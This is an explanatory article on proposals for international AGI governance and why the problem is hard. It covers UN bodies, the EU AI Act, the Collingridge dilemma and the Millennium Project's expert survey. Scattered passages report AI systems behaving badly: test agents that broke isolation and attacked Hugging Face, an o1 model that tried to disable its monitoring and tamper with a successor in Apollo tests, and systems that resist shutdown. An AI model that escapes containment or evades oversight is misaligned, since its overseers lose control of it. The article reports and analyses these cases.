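# Governing Artificial General Intelligence: Proposals for Global Institutions and Why the Problem Is Hard

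## What AGI is and which international rules exist today

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Governing it means deciding who may build it, under what conditions, and who checks that those conditions are met. Many people who work on AGI governance want at least some of it to be international, because a few companies in a few countries build the most capable systems, while an accident or deliberate misuse could harm people anywhere.

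No international body today has a mandate to license, inspect or halt the building of AGI. Several bodies and laws deal with AI more broadly, and whether they cover AGI depends a good deal on how one defines it.

### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

The Millennium Project, a futures-research organisation in Washington, sorts AI into three kinds, which its chief executive, Jerome Glenn, describes in the Club of Rome article *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) covers tools with limited purposes, such as a program that diagnoses cancer or drives a car. Glenn also counts generative AI, which produces text, software or pictures on request, as narrow. AGI, in his definition, would learn, edit its own code to become more and more intelligent, reason abstractly, and act autonomously on many novel problems about as well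 as people or better. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be far more intelligent than AGI, set its own goals and act outside human control. Glenn leaves a grey area between narrow and general AI for the general-purpose systems and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) that became popular in 2025.

Glenn compares ANI to young children, AGI to teenagers and ASI to adults. He argues that just as parents must shape their children before adolescence ends, rules must be in place for the move from ANI to AGI, because nobody could impose them on ASI.

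Glenn also chaired an expert panel that reported in 2025 to the Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly (UNCPGA), a group of former Assembly presidents with no decision-making power in the UN. The panel defined AGI more broadly, as AI that matches or surpasses people across many cognitive tasks. Because this definition is based only on performance, a system that never alters its own code could meet it but not the Millennium Project's definition.

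Self-improvement is also a matter of degree. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. People still run that process, so it is some way from a system that rewrites itself, but it is hard to say when it would become one. A law that applied only once a system "edits its code" would have to define that point. People also disagree about whether any existing system already counts as AGI.

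### Treaties, agencies, licences and compute

A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that ratify it, which usually means that a national parliament or government formally accepts it after signature. A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and procedures and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols. For example, the UN climate convention of 1992 set a general aim, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added emission targets for developed countries. Because a framework convention requires little of states at first, they can agree on it fairly quickly, but substantial duties may never follow.

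An international agency is a standing organisation with its own staff and budget, and with whatever powers its member states give it. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear material in states that have accepted its safeguards, while other agencies only collect data or write standards.

A licence is a national authority's permission to develop or deploy a system. Where the law requires one, developing or deploying the system without it is an offence. The United States has no such requirement for advanced AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and states that it does not create mandatory licensing.

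Certification is an outside body's finding that a system, or a country's licensing procedure, meets a standard. In aviation, national authorities license pilots and airlines, and the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state supervises them. Several proposals for AGI copy this arrangement.

Many proposals also regulate compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run a model. They count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a fragment of a word in the training data). For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens that gives

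6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Regulators like it because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. The hardware is also scarce and physical. According to the United Nations panel, one firm holds at least 80% of the world market at each of several steps in the supply chain: ASML in Europe for the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC in East Asia for leading-edge chip production, and Nvidia in the United States for AI chip design. In 2025 the United States housed 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%. The US and Chinese governments could therefore do much of the enforcing, but either could also prevent it.

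Compute is only a stand-in for ability, though. Developers increasingly improve results by letting a trained model compute for longer before it answers, and a threshold on training compute doesn't count that extra computation.

### The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created two bodies through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel reviews existing research and writes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies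 and other groups compare approaches. Two co-chairs then write a summary. The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI.

The resolution imposes duties on the Panel, the co-chairs and the UN Secretary-General, but none on states or developers. The Panel cannot enter a laboratory or demand a company's test results, so, as its members write in their UN report, government experts mostly see the testing data that developers choose to share. The future of the two bodies is also uncertain, since the Assembly may reconsider their terms at its eighty-second session, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, its broader agreement on digital cooperation.

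The UN General Assembly created the Panel in August 2025 through a resolution adopted without a vote, so the United States did not vote against it. Accounts of the American position sometimes confuse this decision with another from the same day, when the United States cast the only vote against a text. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows that this text concerned cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics.

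In February 2026, the United States voted against the General Assembly's appointment of the Panel's 40 members. It had requested a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Newsday reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The United States has not boycotted the process since. Two Americans sit on the Panel in their personal capacity, and Tanner and colleagues report that a White House adviser spoke at the first Dialogue.

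The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its members found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that checking whether an AI system works as intended "remains an open challenge". They counted more than 40 types of governance instrument in use. Most are at company level, and few measure real effects. At the United Nations briefing that launched the report, a journalist asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to analyse models before release. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and co-chair of the Panel, answered that recommendations would make its work political and damage its ability to supply evidence. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said the members had written the report in about a month and a half, and that it was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" because all 40 members had to agree.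 A comprehensive report is due in 2027.

The first Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs recorded four areas of "emerging convergence". One was that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop and govern AI. Tanner and colleagues note that in the consultations beforehand, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This matters for AGI because the states that vote in the Assembly mostly came to Geneva with priorities other than safety.

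The next Dialogue is set for New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs have the somewhat stronger task of holding consultations between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. This is the closest the resolution comes to calling for a negotiation, but it is far from a mandate to draft a treaty.

China is meanwhile building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

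### The Council of Europe convention and the EU AI Act

Binding rules exist mainly in Europe. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign, though signing alone does not bind them. States that ratify must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Each state chooses how to deal with private companies. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. The parties report to one another at a conference, and the convention provides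 no inspectors or fines.

The EU's AI Act is a regional law, but it applies to any company that offers its models in the EU. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Providers of such models must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

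The Act places stricter duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model in the worked example above would fall just below this threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The 16-month delay that the EU agreed in 2026 applies to a separate part of the Act, which covers high-risk uses of AI such as screening job applicants.

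### Do any of these rules address AGI?

In the Club of Rome article, Glenn lists UN resolutions, the EU and Chinese laws and the Council of Europe treaty, and writes that none of them deals with AGI. An earlier briefing, The Millennium Project's *AGI Background*, says the same about the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement that 28 governments signed at the first AI safety summit in 2023.

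Glenn is right that none of the UN and European texts contains a rule written specifically for AGI. But a law can cover AGI without naming it, so his claim is too strong, most clearly for the AI Act. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has no upper limit on ability, so a company that sold an AGI in Europe would almost certainly be selling a general-purpose model with systemic risk and would have every duty just described. The Act's preamble even mentions loss of control, misalignment with human intent, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Glenn reaches a different conclusion partly because he classes generative AI as "narrow", which makes a law about today's models look like a law about narrow AI. The Council of Europe convention also applies to AI systems whatever their level of intelligence, although its duties are much vaguer.

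The UN Panel studies much of what worries Glenn, but it has no power to act on it. Its report mentions AGI and superintelligence as terms that people sometimes use for AI, and focuses mainly on general-purpose systems. It also warns of losing control of AI agents and lists "self-improving agents" among the long-term prospects, which is close to Glenn's own test for AGI.

None of these instruments requires anyone to get permission before training an AGI. The AI Act exempts military and national-security systems, as well as research before a model reaches the market. The convention leaves out defence, and the UN bodies may discuss only civilian AI. A government that built AGI for its armed forces would fall outside all of them, and a company that kept its system in the laboratory would avoid most of their duties.

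Responses to this gap fall into five camps. The Millennium Project wants a UN agency that would certify national licensing systems. Other writers would divide the work among several specialised bodies, with none in charge of the others. A third camp wants states to build AGI in a joint international project, and a fourth wants a treaty that forbids or delays AGI and superintelligence. The fifth opposes any global institutions for AGI.

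## Why AGI governance is called one of the hardest policy problems

The claim that AGI is the hardest thing people have ever had to govern comes mostly from the Millennium Project, and its wording has changed several times. In *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), Jerome Glenn's team wrote that governing AGI "could be the most complex, difficult management problem humanity has ever faced". Glenn changed "could be" to "is" in his Club of Rome article of November 2025, and repeated the stronger version in an essay on human resilience (Glenn, 2026). The Millennium Project (2026) returned to more cautious wording when it announced its latest report in August, writing "may be the most difficult".

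Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and author of a leading AI textbook, endorsed the 2024 report on its title page. He quoted the "could be" sentence and added that creating AGI before solving the problem "would be a fatal mistake for human civilization". Russell is one of the 55 experts whose views the Millennium Project collected, and he sat on Glenn's UN panel, so he is not an outside judge. The 2024 study offers no evidence for the ranking. Its twelve questions were all about rules and institutions, and none involved comparing AGI with other problems.

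David Wood, a futurist who conducted some of the Millennium Project's interviews, attributes the difficulty to human failings. In *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI*, published on his blog dw2 in 2025, he lists six: people judge too quickly, put their own group first, overrate what they know, tolerate falsehoods, chase short-term rewards and assume that they cannot change the outcome. These failings would hinder agreement on almost anything, but Wood argues that they now combine with a technology that is powerful and hard to understand. He expects that achieving a worldwide pause in building AGI will be "humanity's hardest task over our long history", though he still puts the chance of a pause at about two in three.

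RAND, an American research organisation, makes a more modest claim. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI poses five "hard" problems, but did not call them the hardest. His testimony drew on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. First, one country might suddenly gain a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to strike back. Second, countries that adopt AGI well might overtake those that adopt it badly. Third, people without expertise might get help in making dangerous weapons. Fourth, an AGI might act on its own, against its designers' intentions. Fifth, the race to build AGI might lead to conflict even if the technology disappoints, because governments act on what they think a rival is about to have.

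Mitre also warned that progress on one of these problems could make another worse, the research company NSI (2025) reports under the same title. For example, a government that hurries to get AGI before a rival has less time to check that it can control the result. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies, describes a similar finding by Stafford and colleagues, who modelled a technology race and found that spending on safety can increase the total risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Trade-offs like these are a better reason to call the problem hard than the size of the stakes, since an important problem can have an easy solution.

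### Harm that nobody intended

Glenn argues in the Club of Rome article that technological dangers used to come mainly from human misuse, whereas AGI could also cause harm by itself. International rules work by giving governments and companies reasons to comply, such as the threat of sanctions, but no sanction would deter an AGI that pursued its own aims. If such a system is possible, rules against misuse are not enough, and somebody also has to make sure that the system itself is safe.

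Technology and research can already cause harm without anyone misusing them. The Chernobyl reactor exploded by accident, and a virus that escapes from a laboratory spreads on its own. An AGI would differ from both if it could plan around people's attempts to stop it.

An incident in July 2026 gives this argument some support. During a test of hacking skills, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored. On that account, no person misused the agents to attack the company. But people had given them a hacking task and relied on barriers that failed, which is the kind of mistake that rules for developers could prevent. OpenAI was also able to respond once it found, about a week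 after the attack, that its agents were probably responsible.

That delay supports the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's proposal, in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), that transparency rules should at least ensure that people can trace an AI system's actions to a person, company or state.

### The no-second-chance argument

Glenn said in the Millennium Project's announcement of August 2026 that if people get the starting conditions of AGI wrong, "there may be no second chance". The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

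1. People usually learn to govern a dangerous technology by trial and error. Investigators study plane crashes and reactor accidents, and regulators then change the rules.
2. A serious error with AGI could end human control over it, and people would then be unable to correct the error.
3. Therefore the rules for AGI have to work before the first serious error, without the lessons that such errors normally teach.

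Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Glenn's UN panel defended it by pointing to present systems, some of which already deceive people and try to preserve themselves in tests. Developers are also making systems more autonomous, letting them improve themselves and connecting them to infrastructure. The panel concluded that reliable oversight may be impossible to restore once these trends have gone far enough.

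Another reason is the "shutdown problem", which Doker (2025) discusses in *The Wicked Nature of AGI*. A system can rarely achieve its goal after being switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. Doker cites December 2024 tests of OpenAI's o1 model, in which Apollo Research told the model to achieve a goal at all costs. It tried to disable its monitoring in 5% of cases and to tamper with a successor model in 2%. The tests are old, and the instruction strongly encouraged such behaviour. They show that a model may try to escape correction, but they don't show that it could succeed.

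People also learn from the failures of weaker systems. The Hugging Face attack was a serious error, and its investigators could publish what they learned. Defenders of the argument can reply that developers can study only the failures they can contain, and that a system able to defeat containment may behave differently from one that can't. Nobody can settle this by experiment without taking the risk in question. The argument supports caution, but it does not prove that the first serious error would be final.

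Doker makes a broader case by calling AGI a "wicked problem". Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced the term in 1973 for social problems that have no agreed definition, no point at which they are solved and no conclusive test of a solution. Two of their ten features resemble the no-second-chance argument: every solution is a "one-shot operation", and planners have "no right to be wrong". But Rittel and Webber were describing ordinary public planning, and one of their one-shot examples was a motorway. Their theory also fits poverty, crime and climate change, so it cannot show that AGI is harder than those.

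### One developer's mistake could affect everyone

If an AGI built in one country can harm all the others, no country can fully protect itself through its own laws, however strict. Developers can also move to countries with looser rules. Each country's safety would then depend on the least careful country where someone can build AGI, which is why advocates of global governance want rules that apply everywhere.

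Existing international efforts to govern AI leave out many countries. According to Chesterman, the United Nations checked in 2024 which states had joined the seven most important international initiatives on AI. Only the seven members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had joined all of them, and about a hundred states had joined none.

That figure makes the gap look larger than it currently is for AGI. Most of those hundred states have neither the chips nor the companies to build it, so an agreement among a few states could cover most of the risk for now. That would change if trained models spread. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex facilities, with AI models, which are easy to copy once someone releases their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A treaty limited to the leading states would therefore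 depend on how well their companies protected the weights.

### Rules before knowledge: the Collingridge dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge described a problem that regulators face with any new technology. Early on, they can easily change its course, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. Later, they know much more, but by then companies and users depend on the technology and changing it is expensive.

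Chesterman gives an example of too much regulation and an example of too little. The United States fell behind in stem-cell research after restrictions in 2001, while governments left social media alone for two decades and still struggle with the harms. The EU's AI Act shows how quickly legislation can become outdated. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and legislators had to rush to add generative AI after ChatGPT was released in late 2022.

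With AGI the dilemma could be worse. If an early error were irreversible, waiting to learn more would be impossible rather than just expensive, and governments would have to write the rules when they knew least. Doker accepts this and considers the transition from narrow AI to AGI the best time to regulate. Citing the legal scholar Tobias Mahler, she adds that if AGI is released unregulated, there may no longer be the time and expertise to shape it.

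Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to correct, and Doker recommends flexible rules that regulators revise as they learn. This is sensible for most technologies, but it fits badly with the no-second-chance argument, because revision requires mistakes that people can survive and learn from. Anyone who recommends flexible rules for AGI is assuming that at least the early mistakes will be survivable and instructive.

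### Unsolved alignment and concentrated power

Several proposals make alignment a condition of licensing. The Millennium Project's 2024 report recommends that a developer prove its system's safety and alignment with recognised values before a national licence can receive UN certification. But Glenn writes that leading developers have no viable proposals for preventing the gravest risks, and the UN's Scientific Panel came to a similar conclusion. If nobody can supply the proof, a regulator must either refuse every AGI or license systems on incomplete evidence. Better institutions would not remove this difficulty, because it comes from a gap in the science.

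People would also have to agree on which values count. Doker cites the Moral Machine experiment, in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The preference for saving the young over the old varied widely between regions, but participants mostly agreed that human lives come before animal lives. A treaty would not have to settle every moral dilemma, and states with very different values could agree that an AGI must not deceive its operators or resist being switched off.

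Solving alignment would create another problem, because an aligned AGI does what its controllers want, and there may be very few of them. The better alignment works, the more power they gain. Glenn's UN panel warned of "global monopolies over intelligence, innovation and industrial production". Governance would then have to restrain the people who control AGI as well as the AGI itself.

Preventing the misuse of AGI can conflict with preventing the concentration of power. The obvious ways to keep AGI away from terrorists and careless developers are to let fewer companies build it, keep trained models secret and restrict access to chips. Each gives more power to those who still have access. Hatz notes that a "club" of advanced states could deepen global inequality, a long-standing criticism of the nuclear regime. On its page for *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*,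 The Millennium Project writes that AGI governance will fail if only a small circle of experts and powerful states designs it. Including everyone is fairer, but it brings governments with different priorities into the negotiation.

### Comparison with nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics

The table compares AGI with three other global problems to help assess the claim that AGI is the hardest.

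| Feature | AGI | Nuclear weapons | Climate change | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A few leading developers, more if trained models spread | Nine armed states | Nearly every country, company and household | Any place where a dangerous pathogen emerges |
| Visibility | Large data centres are visible, software mostly isn't | Explosive tests and large facilities are hard to hide | Scientists can measure emissions and warming | Illness is visible, but early spread often isn't |
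| Speed | Months or years, possibly less | Years to build, minutes to use | Decades | Weeks or months |
| Reversibility | Unknown, perhaps none after a loss of control | States can disarm, but nobody can undo a nuclear war | Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries | Outbreaks end, deaths are permanent |
| Private ownership | Mostly private companies | Governments | Private and state companies | Private companies make most vaccines |
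| Benefit from defection | Possibly a decisive lead, with some risk to the defector | Security and status | Cheaper energy | A state that hides an outbreak delays travel and trade bans |

In his 2026 essay, Glenn briefly argues that AGI is harder to govern than nuclear energy because uranium cannot rewrite its own atomic code, is not smarter than people, and reacts in ways that scientists understand. All of this is true, but physics was seldom the main obstacle to nuclear governance. Governments wanted the bomb, and some got it despite the rules. Several respondents to the 2024 study doubted that AGI regulation would work, noting that the UN had failed to stop nuclear proliferation or the use of land mines and could not enforce pledges to cut greenhouse gases.

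The studies that Hatz reviewed give better reasons for thinking AGI is harder to govern than nuclear weapons. AI is software, which is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and it develops faster. Private companies have led the work, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. AI has had no event like the bombing of Hiroshima to give governments a shared sense of danger.

Private ownership of AI makes governance harder because treaties bind states, while companies, as Chesterman stresses, decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed to keeping their digital laws in line with international law but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. Governments can still constrain companies when they choose to, as the United States does by restricting exports of advanced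 chips. Such choices can be unstable, however. The Trump administration moved to rescind wider chip export controls that its predecessor had adopted in January 2025.

Climate change suggests that scientific knowledge may not be enough to govern AGI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends that AI governance learn from the climate regime's regular scientific assessments. That regime has a scientific panel and a series of treaties, yet emissions remain too high. Chesterman calls climate change a slow crisis with fairly clear scientific agreement, and AI a fast one with no agreement and less willingness to act together. AGI is therefore the harder problem in terms of speed and scientific uncertainty.

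AGI is easier to govern in other ways. Cutting emissions means changing how billions of people travel, eat and heat their homes. Pathogens can jump from animals to people almost anywhere, whatever governments agree. By contrast, few companies can build the most capable AI, and they depend on even fewer chip suppliers. Wood lists these suppliers and the largest clusters of chips as places where governments could apply constraints. If AGI does not yet exist, no country has to give it up, as it would a nuclear arsenal or a coal industry. This advantage may shrink because, as Chesterman observes, AI companies have already made much of the economy depend on their success.

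Chesterman calls the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. It helped that only a small number of manufacturers produced the chemicals and that they could develop substitutes. Wood suggests that AGI has a similar substitute, arguing that AI only modestly better than today's could provide most of the benefits people hope for. Governments that believed him would see little loss in giving up AGI, but governments that expected AGI to bring military or economic dominance would see a large sacrifice.

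The incentive to defect also depends on what governments believe about the danger. Burning coal gives a country all the benefit of cheap energy while the rest of the world shares the damage, but secretly building an uncontrollable AGI would also endanger the country that built it. A government that took this risk seriously would have less reason to cheat, but one that expected to stay in control would still have a strong reason.

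AGI governance stands out because private companies control the technology and nobody knows how reversible a failure would be. These features place it among the hardest policy problems, but they don't show that it is harder than all the others. Climate change involves far more actors, and disease outbreaks can start without anyone breaking a rule.

### Gradual progress and the "normal technology" reply

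Some of the arguments depend on whether AGI arrives gradually. If it does, developers and governments can learn from the failures of weaker systems, which makes the no-second-chance argument much less convincing. Competitors would also have more time to catch up, so it would be harder for one company or country to gain lasting dominance. The Collingridge dilemma would remain, though. Governments acted late on social media even though it spread gradually and in plain view.

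If people could always correct or switch off an AGI, unintended harm would be limited to the familiar problem of accidents, and alignment would not have to be perfect before release. But a controllable AGI would make the concentration of power worse, because its owners could rely on it. It could also help them attack other countries.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AGI will be a sudden break. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly, but over decades. A laboratory can invent something quickly, but companies need time to reorganise their work around it, and institutions need time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control during that process, and would rather prepare society to withstand and recover from AI failures than try to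 prevent superintelligence.

Other writers support only parts of this view. Mitre notes that in military history, adopting a technology well has usually mattered more than inventing it first. Chesterman believes existing human-rights and product-liability law can deal with many of AI's harms, but he wants red lines for systems that people could not control or contain.

Slow adoption may protect workers and armies from sudden change, but it does little about a system that causes harm before anyone has adopted it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a developer's test. People detected the attack and responded to it, as Narayanan and Kapoor's view would predict, but the case shows that slow adoption cannot be the only safeguard. Safety also depends heavily on whether developers can still contain such failures as their systems become more capable.

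The two sides also disagree about what a government should do in the meantime. Russell and Glenn want governance in place before anyone creates AGI, because a later correction may be impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that keeping advanced AI in a few hands would concentrate power, create single points of failure, and give society less practice in dealing with the technology. If they are right, a government that restricts AGI too early would cause these problems for no benefit, but if Russell and Glenn are right, a government that waits could lose the chance to act at all.

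## The Millennium Project's study and what its panel preferred

Glenn's case for settling the rules before anyone builds AGI draws on a three-phase study the Millennium Project ran between 2023 and 2026. The organisation works through more than 70 "Nodes", local groups around the world that hold discussions and recruit survey participants. In the first phase, Glenn's team collected the views of 55 well-known figures in AI on 22 questions. In the second, a larger, more mixed panel rated possible rules and institutions. In the third, five authors wrote scenarios of how AGI governance might develop up to 2035.

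According to The Millennium Project, the study led the UNCPGA to ask Glenn to form and chair its expert panel.

### Who the 55 experts were

*International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) covers the first phase of The Millennium Project's study. Its 22 questions are about how AGI might emerge, which values it should have, how to govern it and how to keep control of it. The 55 panelists came from the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Canada, the European Union and Russia. They included the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind, academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two UN officials, a science-fiction writer and several anonymous researchers from China and Russia. The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for this phase. Two of the panelists, Max Tegmark and Jaan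 Tallinn, belong to the Future of Life Institute.

The project interviewed about 25 of the 55. Glenn's team "documented" the other 30, according to its slides, *AGI Global Governance Study* (The Millennium Project, 2023). An earlier notice, *Transition to Artificial General Intelligence study update* (The Millennium Project, 2023), says that the views of those the project did not interview came from recent online interviews and comments. The phase 1 report adds that some people answered in writing.

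That report does not sort the names into these groups. Its list of participants marks only Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as someone whose views came from published material. Notes and links beside the answers point to published sources for at least four others: Tegmark, Elon Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whose entry comes from a scientific paper he co-wrote. One of Russell's answers refers to another question by its number, so he must have seen the questionnaire. An anonymous respondent who had retired from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also comments on the questions themselves. It is unclear which group most of the others belong to.

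The difference matters because someone quoted from a video may never have seen the question their words appear under. Glenn's team chose the passage and where to put it. Publicity for the study has obscured this difference. The Millennium Project's press release, *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (2023), named Altman, Bill Gates and Musk among the experts, but it mentioned "collected insights" as well as interviews. By August 2026, The Millennium Project was describing the whole collection as "interviews with 55 leading AI thinkers".

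People also chose which questions to answer. Only seven people appear under the question about which values should come first in a treaty, and the team printed an answer from ChatGPT under the question about preventing an arms race.

At a presentation of the results, a futures-research group in Finland criticized the selection of experts. The presentation, *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (Heinonen and Pättikangas, 2023), records the group's comment that those selected were overwhelmingly male and mostly from the United States or China. The group wondered whether people from poorer countries or the Nordic welfare states would have answered differently.

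### What the experts disagreed about

Some of the experts opposed regulation almost entirely. David Kelley of AGI Lab wanted governments to remove all rules on AI. Ben Goertzel heads SingularityNET, a network that links AI programs from many developers. He accepted a little regulation but expected large companies to gain control of it and use it to shut out competitors. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought officials were doing more harm than good by regulating a technology they didn't understand.

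Bengio, by contrast, wanted independent audits and limits or bans on systems with unacceptable risks. Russell thought computer hardware would eventually have to block any code that lacked a safety certificate. The retired OECD respondent went furthest and wanted enough military and surveillance capability to enforce an agreement on any government. This person considered a global surveillance dictatorship arguably preferable to extinction, but wanted checks and balances to prevent one.

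Two respondents from China disagreed about when to intervene. An anonymous member of an information-technology association would let companies develop the technology first and intervene once misuse had serious consequences. Yudong Yang of Alibaba replied, in effect, that rules made after a disaster might come too late because AGI could already be in control.

Opinions on alignment ranged from solved to hopeless. Goertzel thought the theoretical problem was already solved, since chatbots could describe what an ethical person would do. The hard part, in his view, was persuading companies and governments to direct AI towards ethical ends. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had given up on alignment after ten years of work and wanted AI development to stop. His answer to Goertzel's point was that a superintelligence would know exactly what people want, but that making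 it care would be difficult. Russell's position was between theirs. He thought perfect alignment was impossible but also unnecessary, because an AI that remained unsure of people's wishes would ask permission before doing anything risky and let them switch it off.

The experts also disagreed about how fast to develop AGI. Altman favoured releasing weaker versions step by step, so that society could learn from them. Tallinn called for a six-month pause on anything more advanced than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and for a limit on training compute. Gates objected that a pause would hurt the "good guys" if it did not also stop everyone else. An anonymous member of the Russian Academy of Science doubted that serious global cooperation was possible, and suspected that any global scheme could quietly protect whichever country was ahead.

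Glenn's team arranged these views by question but did not count how many people held each one, so readers could draw different messages from them. One key finding in the press release was that enforcement might need extraordinary powers, "potentially including military capabilities". In their summary of the same report, Heinonen and Pättikangas wrote that "many of the respondents" said nobody should regulate the development of AGI itself. Their slides also include a proposal to the Finnish government that cites the experts in support of a UN agency. Phase 1 is useful as a collection of arguments, but it does not show which ones most experts accept.

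### How the Delphi survey worked

The Millennium Project used a Real-Time Delphi, a survey with a single online questionnaire. Participants could return as often as they liked to read other people's comments and change their own answers. In a traditional Delphi survey, experts answer a series of questionnaires, and the organisers base each new one on the previous answers. The Millennium Project ran its survey from 15 November to 31 December 2023 and published the results in April 2024.

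Glenn's team wanted a broader panel than in phase 1 because they thought AGI governance would need politicians, lawyers, diplomats and ethicists as well as AI experts. The Nodes and the project's other contacts recruited the panel. In all, 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 of them answered at least one question.

The survey had twelve questions. In the first six, participants scored 41 possible requirements out of 10. In each of the next five, they rated how effective one model of global governance would be, on a five-step scale from very high to very low. In the last, they could describe a model of their own.

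For the requirements, the team published only the percentage of raters who gave a 9 or a 10, not the averages or the number of people who rated each item. The 2,109 answers average about 176 per question, so each list probably had fewer than 200 raters.

### Which requirements the panel rated highest

The table shows the strongest and weakest items, with some from the middle that matter for the project's own proposal.

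| Requirement | Share giving 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable the human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention | 75% |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI, never as a person | 74% |
| Unauthorised people or machines cannot operate or change an AGI | 73% |
| People and automatic systems can turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules | 70% |
| An AGI may not manipulate people by subliminal or psychological techniques | 68% |
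| The UN agency can address and deter AGI arms races | 66% |
| Developers prove safety before the UN certifies a national licence | 57% |
| Authorised third parties make unannounced inspections | 47% |
| Countries have AGI licensing procedures, as a "trust label" | 39% |
| The agency can intercept chip sales and electricity for serious repeat offenders | 38% |
| Every AGI contains UN governance software | 33% |
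| Embedded software audits every AGI continuously | 29% |
| An AGI has a rich self-reflective and compassionate capability | 29% |
| The agency learns from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties | 28% |

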